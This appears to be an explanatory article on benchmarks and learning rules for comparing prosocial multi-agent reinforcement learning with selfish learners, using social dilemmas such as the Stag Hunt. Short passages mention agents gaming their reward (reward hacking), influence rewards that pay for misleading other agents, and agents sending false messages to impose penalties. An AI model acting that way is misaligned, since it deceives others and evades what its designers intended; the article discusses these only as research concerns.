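# Benchmarks and datasets for comparing prosocial learning algorithms with ordinary reinforcement learning

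## What prosocial learning means and what it is compared with

A prosocial learning algorithm trains an artificial agent so that outcomes for others affect what it learns to do. It is usually compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise its own reward and treats any other agents as part of the environment. Researchers run both kinds of learner in the same simulated games, sometimes with people or pre-trained agents they have not trained with as partners, and compare their rewards and behaviour. Most of this work belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that takes many of its games from economics and philosophy.

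### Reinforcement learning, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an external environment step by step. At each step the agent's policy, a rule that maps its current information to an action, picks what to do. The environment responds with a new observation, and a reward function puts a number on the action in the state where the agent took it. The goal is a policy that makes the expected sum of those numbers as large as possible. Over one episode, meaning one play of the game from start to finish, that sum is the return:

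G = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step and r_T is the reward at the last. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

The definition does not specify what the reward measures. In a foraging game, the designer usually counts only the food the agent eats. The designer could also count the food the agent's neighbours eat, and some prosocial algorithms consist of little more than that change.

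During training, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy based on experience, and the agent has to try actions that do not yet look best in order to discover better ones. To test the agent, researchers normally freeze the policy and record its return over new episodes. This is fairly simple with a single agent, but when there are several, researchers must also choose which other agents take part in the test, because an agent that does well with its training partners may do badly with others.

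The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. As *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) describes it, every agent observes the state at each step, takes an action, and receives a reward that depends on the state and on all the agents' actions. With only one agent, the model reduces to the Markov decision process, the usual model for a lone learner, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. With more than one, the best policy for each agent depends on what the others are doing, so theorists look for an equilibrium instead. The most familiar kind is a set of policies from which no agent gains by switching alone, though an equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for every agent.

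The rewards in such a game can be individual, so that each agent learns from its own payoff, or common, so that all agents learn from the group's total. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses individual rewards. Each player has its own view of the state and learns its own policy from its own experience, which is called independent learning. A standard version is independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), in which each agent separately runs the same policy-gradient method. A policy-gradient method shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, and the "proximal" variant limits how much one update can change the policy.

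Independent learning is easy to set up, but each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Suppose two agents forage at two berry patches. Both find the left patch richer and go there more often, so it becomes crowded and what they learned about it is no longer true. This problem is called non-stationarity. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists it among the field's main challenges, along with credit assignment, the problem of working out whose action earned a reward. Credit assignment is especially troublesome under common reward, and it can also be difficult for a prosocial learner that takes in other agents' rewards.

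### Social dilemmas

Prosocial learning ought to matter most in social dilemmas, which are games where each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. For example, four flatmates share a kitchen, and washing up takes each of them ten minutes an evening. Any one of them can save the ten minutes by leaving a pan in the sink, and one dirty pan does little harm. But if all four do it, nobody can cook, and they are all worse off than if they had all washed up. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) distinguishes greed and fear as motives for defecting in such games. A flatmate may leave the pan out of greed, because the others will wash up anyway, or out of fear of being the only one scrubbing.

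An independent learner with an individual reward is like a flatmate who considers only his own time and dinners. It does slightly better on evenings when it skips the washing-up than if it had washed up, so the update makes skipping more likely. The other learners learn the same way. Once the kitchen is filthy, exploration by one agent doesn't fix the problem, because an agent that washes up alone does all the work and gets only a fraction of the benefit.

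Tennant and colleagues note that "selfish" learners, trained on their own game reward, often learn to defect in social dilemmas, whereas people who play the same games find ways to cooperate. But they also mention mechanisms, such as letting agents choose their partners, that may lead learners to moral policies without any change to the reward. A comparison therefore has to run the ordinary learner in the game being studied rather than assume it will fail there.

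### Three things called prosocial

People apply the word "prosocial" to an agent's reward, to its learning rule and to its behaviour, and the three can come apart.

A prosocial reward depends partly on other agents' payoffs or actions. In the simplest case, the designer adds the partner's payoff to the agent's own and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Tennant and colleagues also describe rewards for equal payoffs and penalties for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. The learning algorithm itself can be ordinary. The experiments they review used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

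A learning rule can take account of others even when the reward does not. Some algorithms have each agent consider how its partners are learning, and so how its actions now will change what they do later. Such an agent may steer its partner towards cooperation because cooperation raises its own reward, so the partner's payoff matters to it only as a means to that end. Tennant and colleagues treat this as related work and leave it out of their review because it is not strictly about morality. It is harder to leave out of a comparison of learning algorithms, because outcomes for others do affect what such an agent learns, if only indirectly, and its conduct may look the same as that of an agent whose reward includes the partner's payoff.

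Prosocial behaviour is observable behaviour such as sharing, helping, or holding back from a common resource. Agents can learn it from a selfish reward, and a prosocial reward doesn't guarantee it. For example, an agent rewarded only for equality already gets its full reward when every player defects, because their payoffs are equal. This is a likely reason why the equality agent was the least efficient learner of the five types of moral agent in the experiments that Tennant and colleagues review, although all five learned full cooperation across three social dilemma games, given enough exploration and time.

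A benchmark records an agent's behaviour, and researchers have to infer the cause. For example, an agent in a fishing game may leave some fish in the pond because its reward includes its neighbours' catch, because the neighbours punish overfishing, or because it was trained too briefly to fish well. Researchers can separate these explanations only by changing the conditions, such as by removing the neighbours' means of punishment, replacing the neighbours, or training the agent for longer, and checking whether it still leaves fish.

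The choice of scores matters for the same reason. If the score is the same as the reward one algorithm trained on, that algorithm has an advantage that is weak evidence of how well it behaves. Tennant and colleagues recommend measuring things that the reward function does not directly encode, partly to catch reward hacking, where an agent collects high reward without behaving as its designer intended. They measure the collective return, equality between the players, the minimum payoff, and how much each agent cooperates towards the end of training. Returns of 9 and 1 add up to the same collective return as 5 and 5, but the minimum is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second.

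Psychologists use "prosocial learning" in a different sense, to mean learning which actions benefit another person. For example, a volunteer might learn by trial and error which of two options earns money for a stranger. The term here describes what the person learns and does not imply a special learning rule. An ordinary reinforcement learner would pass such a test if its designer set its reward equal to the stranger's earnings.

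### A motive from alignment research

One reason for the comparison comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Cameron Berg made the case in *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. Many safety proposals include a human decision-maker, such as the judge who decides which side has won an argument in "safety via debate". Berg infers that these proposals implicitly rely on the computations in the human brain that make people comfortable entrusting the decision to a human, and he identifies those computations with prosocial or moral cognition. As support, he points out that few people would want a psychopath as the judge.

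Under Berg's plan, researchers would first combine the social neuroscience literature, especially its computational models, into a rigorous account of the algorithms behind human prosocial behaviour. They would then work out how to build those algorithms into AI systems, which Berg expects to use something close to model-based reinforcement learning (the agent learns a model of how the world responds and plans with it). He presents the idea as part of Steven Byrnes's wider programme to reverse-engineer human social instincts. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assumes that somebody has already worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and now needs to know what code to write for the reward function, the training setup and the test protocols.

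One objection Berg anticipates is that human morality is a poor model, full of envy and short-sightedness. He answers that designers could copy the good parts, but concedes that this may be too simple, since a capacity to love one's neighbour may bring with it a capacity to hate the neighbour's killer. He puts more weight on the human ability to criticise one's own values. Another objection is that human values might become dangerous in a far more intelligent system. Berg replies that goals and intelligence vary independently, and that among humans intelligence has no meaningful correlation with prosocial behaviour. One commenter thought the lack of correlation was weak evidence because humans differ so little in intelligence, which seems right.

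Another commenter raised the objection most relevant to benchmarks. They expected the research to yield "some toy models with some very simplistic pro-sociality" and nothing fit for hard moral dilemmas. They argued that we want humans in the loop because they can handle novel situations, not because they have a vague goodwill towards others. They allowed that seeing concretely how the approach fails might be valuable, but not enough to justify a great deal of neuroscience. A reply suggested that prosocial behaviour depends on roughly equal power, as the human treatment of non-pet animals shows. Researchers could test this by training agents with very different amounts of computing power together and seeing whether the behaviour holds.

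Berg replied to related objections in the thread. One reader argued that people become trustworthy through decades of social experience, which no simple formula can reproduce. Berg answered that young children and even chimpanzees help others spontaneously, so experience may only fine-tune core algorithms that are present from the start. Running those algorithms in training might then supply the experience as well. Asked whether human prosociality holds only among rough equals, he said he had not yet given this much thought. When a reader cited a study that found a correlation of 0.44 between self-reported empathy and the speed of prosocial learning, he agreed that the sample was too small to put much weight on the exact figure.

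None of this answers the toy-model objection. Berg's post is a proposal and reports no experiment. We would need tests to learn how an artificial learner with a borrowed prosocial rule would act in an unfamiliar situation, because we cannot infer that from the helpfulness of toddlers.

### What a comparison can ask

Such tests use benchmarks and datasets. A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as games, with rules for who plays with whom, how much training each side may have, and how performance is scored. A dataset is a record of behaviour, for instance the choices that several hundred people made in a sharing game. When a new algorithm is tested on a benchmark, its actions can affect what happens in the game. Because a dataset is fixed, researchers can use it to check how well a model predicts the recorded choices, but not how those people would have responded if the other player had acted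 differently.

With either kind of material, it helps to be clear about which of four questions is being asked, since their answers may differ.

1. Does the group do better? The natural measure is the collective return, the sum of the returns of all agents, in a group of prosocial learners and in a group of ordinary ones. A higher total is compatible with a very unequal division of it.

2. Does the prosocial agent itself do better? To find out, researchers have to put it among ordinary learners and look at its own return. The one flatmate who always washes up gives the household a cleaner kitchen and himself less free time. Berg makes a similar point when he remarks that trusting is a bad idea where conditions are unforgiving to "suckers". Groups made up wholly of prosocial agents cannot settle this, because nobody in them is out to exploit anyone.

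3. Does the behaviour survive new partners? Agents that train together can settle into private conventions, such as one always taking the left side of the field. Cooperation of that sort may collapse when a stranger arrives who does not know the convention, or who defects.

4. Does any advantage survive scaling? More agents make more work for a rule under which each agent keeps track of every other: 4 agents form 12 such directed pairs, 100 agents form 9,900. Longer training can also change the result, in either direction. The ordinary learner may catch up, or it may merely become better at defecting.

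## The learning rules under comparison

Answering any of these questions requires at least two learning rules, and the choice of the ordinary one matters as much as the choice of the prosocial one. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents with six rules in nine social dilemma games. Four are standard methods for training several agents, and the other two mix other agents' rewards into each agent's own. Other researchers have proposed rules based on guilt and envy, influence, reciprocity, or payments between agents.

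Most of these rules keep a standard learning algorithm and change only the rewards it learns from. Suppose five agents are foraging in an orchard, and at one step one picks an apple worth 1 while the other four get nothing. With individual rewards, the picker learns from a reward of 1 and the others from 0. Another rule may give the five agents a different set of rewards for the same event.

### IPPO with individual and with common reward

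IPPO repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies, and each agent records what it observed, did and received.
2. Each agent has a critic, a network that predicts the return from that agent's own observations. The algorithm uses it to work out the advantage A of every action, meaning how much better things went than the critic predicted.
3. The algorithm adjusts each policy so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.
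4. The agents play a new batch with the new policies.

In step 3, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It then maximises the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where "clip" holds ρ within ε of 1. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 2, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 raises this quantity from 2 to 2.4, and raising ρ further gains nothing. The purpose, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains, is to learn quickly without becoming unstable.

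IPPO is a strong baseline. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that on a set of cooperative StarCraft battles, IPPO with little tuning matched or beat leading methods that learn one joint value function. So when IPPO agents defect in a social dilemma, the cause is more likely their reward than a weak algorithm. In Guo and colleagues' main IPPO results, all agents share one policy network, which speeds up training. The agents are still selfish learners, because each action gets credit only for the reward of the agent that took it.

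In the common-reward version, the designer replaces each agent's own reward with the group's total or an equal share of it. With equal shares, the apple gives each of the five agents a reward of 0.2. Dividing by five changes the scale of the reward but not which policies are best. Because outcomes for others now affect what each agent learns, this is technically a prosocial learner, and the simplest one, although researchers mostly use it as a baseline.

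### Credit assignment and lazy agents

Under common reward, each onlooker gets 0.2 for whatever it was doing when the picker took the apple. If an onlooker was walking in circles, its update makes walking in circles a little more likely. These accidental effects average out, but only over many episodes. If the five agents' apple counts vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of the total is five times that of a single count. Measuring the effect of one agent's foraging with the same precision therefore takes about five times as many episodes, or about 100 times as many with 100 agents.

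In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) use the term "spurious rewards" for rewards that result from teammates' actions, which an agent usually cannot observe. They cite an older experiment by Claus and Boutilier, whose independent Q-learners could not tell a teammate's exploration from randomness in the game and failed at a two-player problem with only three actions each.

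Common reward can also produce lazy agents. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. If one player becomes the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other player shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs.

The term has since acquired other meanings. Guo and colleagues use it for agents that benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant that looks like the opposite of laziness. In groups where every agent shares rewards in the same proportion, some agents neglect their own foraging and do the prosocial work for everyone, whoever their partners are.

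Researchers disagree about whether common reward belongs in the comparison. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, left it out because they wanted to study how altruism emerges in individuals, and common reward assumes that question away. They add that agents with a group reward overfit to their partners. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, object that selfish learners can exploit such agents, and that real agents often have no access to each other's rewards. These are good reasons not to deploy common reward, but weak reasons to leave it out of a benchmark, because without it nobody can tell whether a more elaborate rule achieves more than adding up the rewards would.

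### MAPPO and VDN

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) uses the name multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) for PPO with a critic that takes in global information, and IPPO for PPO in which the policy and critic both use local observations. MAPPO uses the critic only during training, so trained agents can still act on their own observations. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) applies the method to a public goods game on a grid, where the critic takes in the state of the whole grid and each agent acts on its local view.

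A critic with a wider view can ease credit assignment. Suppose the orchard agents learn from common reward and the critic's input shows the picker standing next to a ripe apple. The critic may predict 0.18 of the coming 0.2 reward, so the onlooker walking in circles gets an advantage of only 0.02. However, Guo and colleagues report that MAPPO trained less stably than IPPO, because a network that takes in every agent's observations has more to learn.

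They also describe the shared critic as encouraging prosocial behaviour. That seems right only if the critic predicts a common return. If it predicted individual returns, it would help each agent learn selfish behaviour more efficiently. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO* defines both methods for a shared reward, so comparing MAPPO in that form with IPPO on individual reward changes both the critic and the reward.

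Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, also start from a team reward but try to learn who earned it. Each agent i has a network that puts a value on its action aᵢ given its own history of observations hᵢ, and the team's value is the sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

The algorithm compares this sum with the team reward that follows plus the value predicted for the next step, then adjusts all the networks to bring the sum closer to that total. When an agent picks an apple, the total includes a reward of 1. Over many episodes, the observation that best predicts this reward is an apple within reach. Only the picker has that observation, so most of the value comes to be assigned to its network. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, and these choices also maximise the sum.

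Because VDN adds up individual values, it can't represent every team reward. Suppose two miners earn 8 each if they dig for gold together and nothing if either digs alone. In any additive formula, the value when both dig plus the value when neither does must equal the value when only the first digs plus the value when only the second does. Here that would require 16 + 0 = 0 + 0, so no additive formula fits. Guo and colleagues attribute VDN's weaker results in their harder games to this limitation. VDN also uses Q-learning, while IPPO uses a policy-gradient method, so a gap between their results may have nothing to do with how they treat the team.

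### Rules that use other agents' rewards

Reward exchange covers the ground between individual and common reward. Guo and colleagues take the rule from earlier work by Richard Willis and colleagues. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other n−1 agents:

Uᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1−s)/(n−1) · (sum of the others' rewards)

Here Uᵢ is the number that agent i learns from. With s = 0.5, the picker gets 0.5 and each onlooker 0.125. These still add up to 1 because the rule only redistributes reward. Setting s = 1 gives individual reward, and s = 1/n gives common reward in equal shares.

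The ratio of an agent's gain from a neighbour's apple to its gain from its own is easier to interpret than s. In the orchard it is 0.125/0.5, or a quarter. In a two-player game, the same s = 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, which is common reward, so the same value of s may mean something different in another group. Guo and colleagues therefore fix the ratio at a quarter, a half and three quarters, and calculate s for each game. They suggest that keeping some individual incentive makes credit assignment easier, which would explain why partial exchange beat common reward in their river-cleaning game. Work on the Stag Hunt, a small game about whether to risk relying on a partner, uses a similar rule, a weighted sum of an agent's own reward and its partner's.

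Social value orientation (SVO) gives each agent a target for how reward should divide between itself and the rest. McKee and colleagues take the idea from interdependence theory in psychology, which holds that people respond to a game's payoffs as they themselves value them, and not simply to the payoffs in the rules. The rule first computes the reward angle:

θ = arctan(mean reward of the others / rᵢ)

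An angle of 0 degrees means that the agent gets everything, 45 degrees that it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90 degrees that it gets nothing while the others get something. The agent then learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w·|target angle − θ|

with angles in radians and a weight w. The picker in the orchard is at 0 degrees. If its target is 45 degrees, the rule subtracts w·π/4 from its 1, which leaves 0.84 with w = 0.2, a value McKee and colleagues used. Each onlooker is at 90 degrees, just as far from the target on the other side, so it gets −0.16. In practice McKee and colleagues smooth rewards over time, so a single apple would not produce such extreme angles.

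The angle depends only on the proportions between rewards, so one apple each and a hundred apples each match a 45-degree target equally well, and only the rᵢ term favours the hundred. A 90-degree agent, which McKee and colleagues call altruistic, avoids the penalty whenever it has nothing and the others have anything at all. The penalty never exceeds w·π/2 for targets and rewards in this range. If a designer raised the reward per apple from 1 to 10 without changing w, the penalty would count for a tenth as much relative to the apples.

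At the other end, an agent with a 0-degree target is mildly competitive rather than simply selfish, because it does better when the others have less. With w = 0.2, the picker keeps its full reward of 1, but each onlooker is 90 degrees off target and gets −0.31. McKee and colleagues call these agents individualistic and use them as their selfish case. The difference may be large. In Guo and colleagues' two-player Coins game, 0-degree agents had a return of about 12, compared with 39 for individual reward in their reward-exchange test. Setting w to zero would give a fairer selfish baseline.

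Inequity aversion penalises differences in reward. Hughes and colleagues start from a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed for human behaviour:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n−1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n−1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all other agents j. The α term lowers an agent's utility when others have more, and the β term lowers it when the agent has more. Hughes and colleagues liken these effects to envy and guilt, respectively. When one of five agents picks an apple worth 1, it learns from a reward of 1 − β and each of the four onlookers learns from −α/4. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the strongest values in their search, these rewards are 0.95 and −1.25, so the onlookers' rewards total −5.

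The α term can be prosocial because it motivates punishment, even though a neighbour's loss satisfies it just as well as one's own gain. Agents in these games can fire a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and an agent with a high α has a reason to fire it at whoever is ahead. This punishes overharvesters when they are ahead. The β term directly reduces the temptation to overharvest, without punishment, but Hughes and colleagues note that agents with it are easy to exploit.

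Because agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, Hughes and colleagues compare running totals of reward that fade over time, eⱼ(t) = γλ·eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t), where γ is the discount factor and λ is another setting between 0 and 1. With γλ = 0.9, an apple from five steps ago still counts as 0.59, so an agent that ate then is only 0.41 behind one that eats now. They argue that the penalties act as an early warning because they arrive during the overharvesting rather than much later, when the apples have run out. The benefit disappeared when they delayed the penalties.

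### Rules that use other agents' actions

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what others do. The agent learns from α·e + β·c, where e is its reward from the game, c is its influence, and α and β are weights unrelated to those in inequity aversion. To compute c, the algorithm compares another agent's probabilities for its next action, given what the influencer did, with what those probabilities would have been on average across the other actions the influencer could have taken. c is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, summed over all the other agents.

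In the orchard, the apple itself adds nothing to c. But suppose the picker's move towards the tree makes one onlooker 90% likely to follow, compared with 50% on average, and doesn't affect the others. Then c = 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. In one of Jaques and colleagues' runs, an influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so others could read its movements as a sign of food.

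The formula would give the same reward for a move that misled the onlooker. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the reward applies whether or not the influence benefits anyone, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative. They think the danger is smaller when agents influence each other only through messages, because a listener that learns from its own game reward can ignore a speaker that does not help it. On a strict reading, this rule is borderline prosocial, because what the agent learns depends more on others' actions than on how well the others do.

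Eccles and colleagues' reciprocity rule needs two kinds of agent. Innovators are ordinary selfish learners. Imitators also learn from the game's reward, but lose reward when they are more or less "nice" than the innovator:

extra reward = −(N(imitator) − N(innovator))²

N is a fading sum of how nice an agent's recent actions were. In one version, researchers write the measure by hand, for instance by counting how often an agent takes coins at its partner's expense. In the other, a network learns to predict the imitator's return before and after taking the innovator's action into account, and the difference is the action's niceness. If the innovator is the picker and taking the apple lowers an imitator's expected return from 10 to 9.8, the action's niceness is −0.2. An imitator whose own N is 0 then loses 0.04, before scaling, and can recover it by behaving equally badly.

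Cooperation has to come from the innovator, which learns that the imitator soon responds to unfriendly acts in kind. Imitation therefore has to happen within an episode, while the consequences can still affect the innovator. The learned version works only in symmetric games, because the algorithm trains the niceness network on the innovator's behaviour and then applies it to the imitator's.

### Gifts, learned incentives and changing rewards

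Agents can also reward or penalize each other as they learn. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such methods. In gifting, each agent has an extra action that rewards another agent. If each onlooker used it to send the picker 0.1, the picker would learn from a reward of 1.4. In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent learns a function that sets the incentives it sends according to what the others have just done. Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE) uses tokens of a fixed size x.

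A fixed incentive can stop working when the rewards in the game change size. Altmann and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and the player it exploits gets −3. MATE adds 2x to each player's payoff when both cooperate, and moves x from a lone defector to its victim. With x = 1, a player facing a cooperator gets 1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. If the game's payoffs are multiplied by 10 and x stays at 1, the player gets −8 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, so defecting is again the better choice, even though only the scale of the game has changed.

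Altmann and colleagues' own method, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), calculates incentives from differences between agents' rewards. An agent whose latest step went at least as well as its critic predicted reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with a difference Δ, its own average reward in the current training epoch minus the reported reward. The reporting agent adds the lowest Δ it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest Δ it has sent from its own.

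Suppose the orchard agents have averaged 0.2 so far and only the picker's step went well. Each onlooker replies with 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The picker then learns from 0.2 and each onlooker from 0.8. These rewards total 3.4, so DRIVE creates reward as well as moving it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated exploitation leads to a swap of the defector's and victim's payoffs, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Multiplying all rewards in an epoch by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the choices. Adding a constant to them doesn't either, because the constant cancels out of every difference.

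DRIVE treats a gap in rewards as a sign of exploitation. The picker loses 0.8 whether it took the last apple on a neighbour's tree or walked to a distant one that nobody else wanted. The method also depends on honest messages. Altmann and colleagues concede that an agent could impose undeserved penalties by sending false replies. If no agent follows the protocol, DRIVE reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

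### What each rule needs to observe

These rules differ in how much they reveal to an agent, or to its training algorithm, about the others.

| Rule | Others' rewards | Others' actions | Other information about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, individual reward | none | none | none |
| IPPO, common reward | group total | none | none |
| MAPPO, shared reward | group total | none | global state, for the critic |
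| VDN | group total | all, in training | joint training of all networks |
| Reward exchange | sum over the others | none | none |
| SVO | mean over the others | none | none |
| Inequity aversion | each agent's fading total | none | none |
| Influence, basic version | none | all | other agents' policies |
| Influence, learned model | none | all | none; the agent learns to predict actions |
| LIO | not part of the incentive function's input | all | full view of the game |
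| Learned reciprocity | none | the innovator's | the innovator's states |
| DRIVE | neighbours' rewards, by message | none | neighbours' reward differences, by message |

Opponent shaping, in which an agent allows for how its partner will learn, often demands more than any of these, namely the partner's parameters.

Extra information can raise an agent's score even if the agent isn't prosocial. For example, an agent that can see what the others are doing can avoid crowded trees. Jaques and colleagues checked for this by giving some ordinary learners the other agents' actions as input but no reward for influence. These learners scored higher than the standard baseline. Agents with the influence reward eventually scored higher still, and only this further gain is evidence for the influence reward. The researchers ran a similar control for the version in which agents learn to predict each other,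 training agents with the prediction network but without the influence reward.

Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents observe every player's fading reward total at each step, and their reward also depends on these totals. A selfish agent that observes the same totals would control for the extra information. For reward exchange, the natural control is IPPO on common reward, because subtracting an agent's own reward from the group's total gives the sum of the others' rewards. IPPO on individual reward is a weaker control because its training uses no information about the others' rewards.

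## Small games whose solutions are known

The simplest tests of a learning rule are matrix games, in which players simultaneously choose from a few actions and a small table gives each player's payoff. Researchers can calculate the equilibria by hand. If two learners settle on payoffs of 1 each when another equilibrium would give them 2 each, they have missed a better stable outcome. In a large simulated world, researchers often don't know the best achievable return, and a low score could have many causes.

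### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. It takes two to catch the stag, and a player who turns up alone gets gored. Foraging pays the same whatever the other player does. One version has these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 hunts | Player 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Player 1 forages | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

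It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt, because either would drop from 2 to 1 by switching to foraging. It is also an equilibrium for both to forage, because either would drop from 1 to −2 by switching to hunting. The two motives for defecting are greed and fear, and only fear is present here, because nobody gains by foraging while their partner hunts.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether a designer who controls only one of the two agents would do better to make it prosocial. Their agent maximises

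U = (1−α)·own reward + α·partner's reward

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 gives both rewards equal weight, and one with α = 1 is selfless. With two players, this weighting is the same as reward exchange with s = 1−α, so two agents with α = 0.5 learn from a common reward.

Suppose an agent thinks its partner will hunt with probability p. If it is selfish, its expected utilities are:

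- hunting: 2p − 2(1−p) = 4p − 2
- foraging: 1

It hunts if 4p − 2 ≥ 1, which means p ≥ 0.75. With α = 0.5, the agent values each outcome at the average of the two payoffs. When only one player hunts, that average is −0.5, whichever player it is. The expected utilities become:

- hunting: 2p − 0.5(1−p) = 2.5p − 0.5
- foraging: −0.5p + (1−p) = 1 − 1.5p

The agent now hunts if 4p ≥ 1.5, or p ≥ 0.375. The threshold has halved, partly because foraging might leave the partner to be gored, so the agent no longer treats it as safe.

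For the general case, let h be the payoff when both hunt, c the payoff for foraging while the partner hunts, m the payoff when both forage, and g the payoff for hunting alone. The threshold is

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

which is (3 − 3α)/4 for the table above. Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem covers every game with h > c ≥ m > g. It concerns the basin of attraction of joint hunting, meaning the set of starting beliefs from which two learners end up hunting together. In their model, each agent does whatever is best given its belief about its partner, then shifts the belief towards what the partner actually did. If both agents start above their thresholds, both hunt, both become more confident, and they go on hunting. If both start below, they forage for good. If one starts above and one below, the outcome depends on who adjusts faster. Since p* falls as α rises, the basin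 grows when either agent becomes more prosocial.

If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two selfish agents are certain to end up hunting from 6% of starting points (0.25 × 0.25) and certain to end up foraging from 56%. These figures become 16% and 28% if one agent has α = 0.5, and 39% and 14% if both do.

The theorem also gives a level of α above which hunting is the better choice whatever the partner does. That level is (m − g)/(c − g), which here is 3/3 = 1. So with these payoffs only a completely selfless agent is sure to hunt, and α = 0.5 makes hunting more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

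Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained pairs of policy-gradient agents with α = 0 or 0.5, keeping the payoffs at 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging while varying the penalty for hunting alone. Selfish pairs often ended up foraging when that penalty was high. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although some pairs still failed. The prosocial agent improved its own long-run payoff even though its partner stayed selfish, which is a stronger result than a higher group total.

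### Five players, grid worlds and Pong

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's five-player games, the benefit of making one agent prosocial depended on how the agents were connected. Each agent chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours in a network. In a star network, where four agents are connected only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group learned to hunt. In a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little influence, and sometimes even many were not enough.

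This may be because, with a payoff of −2 for hunting alone, a selfish agent on the full network hunts only if it expects at least three of its four neighbours to hunt, while an agent at the tip of the star depends on only one neighbour.

The hardest case was the weak-link game. Each of the five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. With A = 2, everyone receives 5 if all choose 5, but if one player switches to 0, the other four receive −5 each. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that coordination remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high. One likely reason is that agents begin by acting at random. The average effort is then 2.5, but the lowest of the five averages only about 0.6. An agent that raises its effort therefore usually lowers its own payoff without helping anyone, so even a prosocial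 agent has little reason to continue.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also built four larger games with a similar structure, three of them on a 5×5 grid:

- In the Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 to whoever picks it. Two agents who step on the stag together get 5 each, while an agent who does so alone loses points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
- In Harvest, a young plant is worth 1 to the picker, but a mature plant is worth 2 to both agents, whoever picks it. This is a different game from the apple-gathering Harvest in other social-dilemma research.
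- In Escalation, the agents earn 1 each whenever they step together onto a lit square, after which an adjacent square lights up. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty proportional to its length.
- Escalation Pong is an adaptation of the Atari game. Every hit earns both players 1, and when one player misses, the *other* pays a penalty that grows with the number of hits so far.

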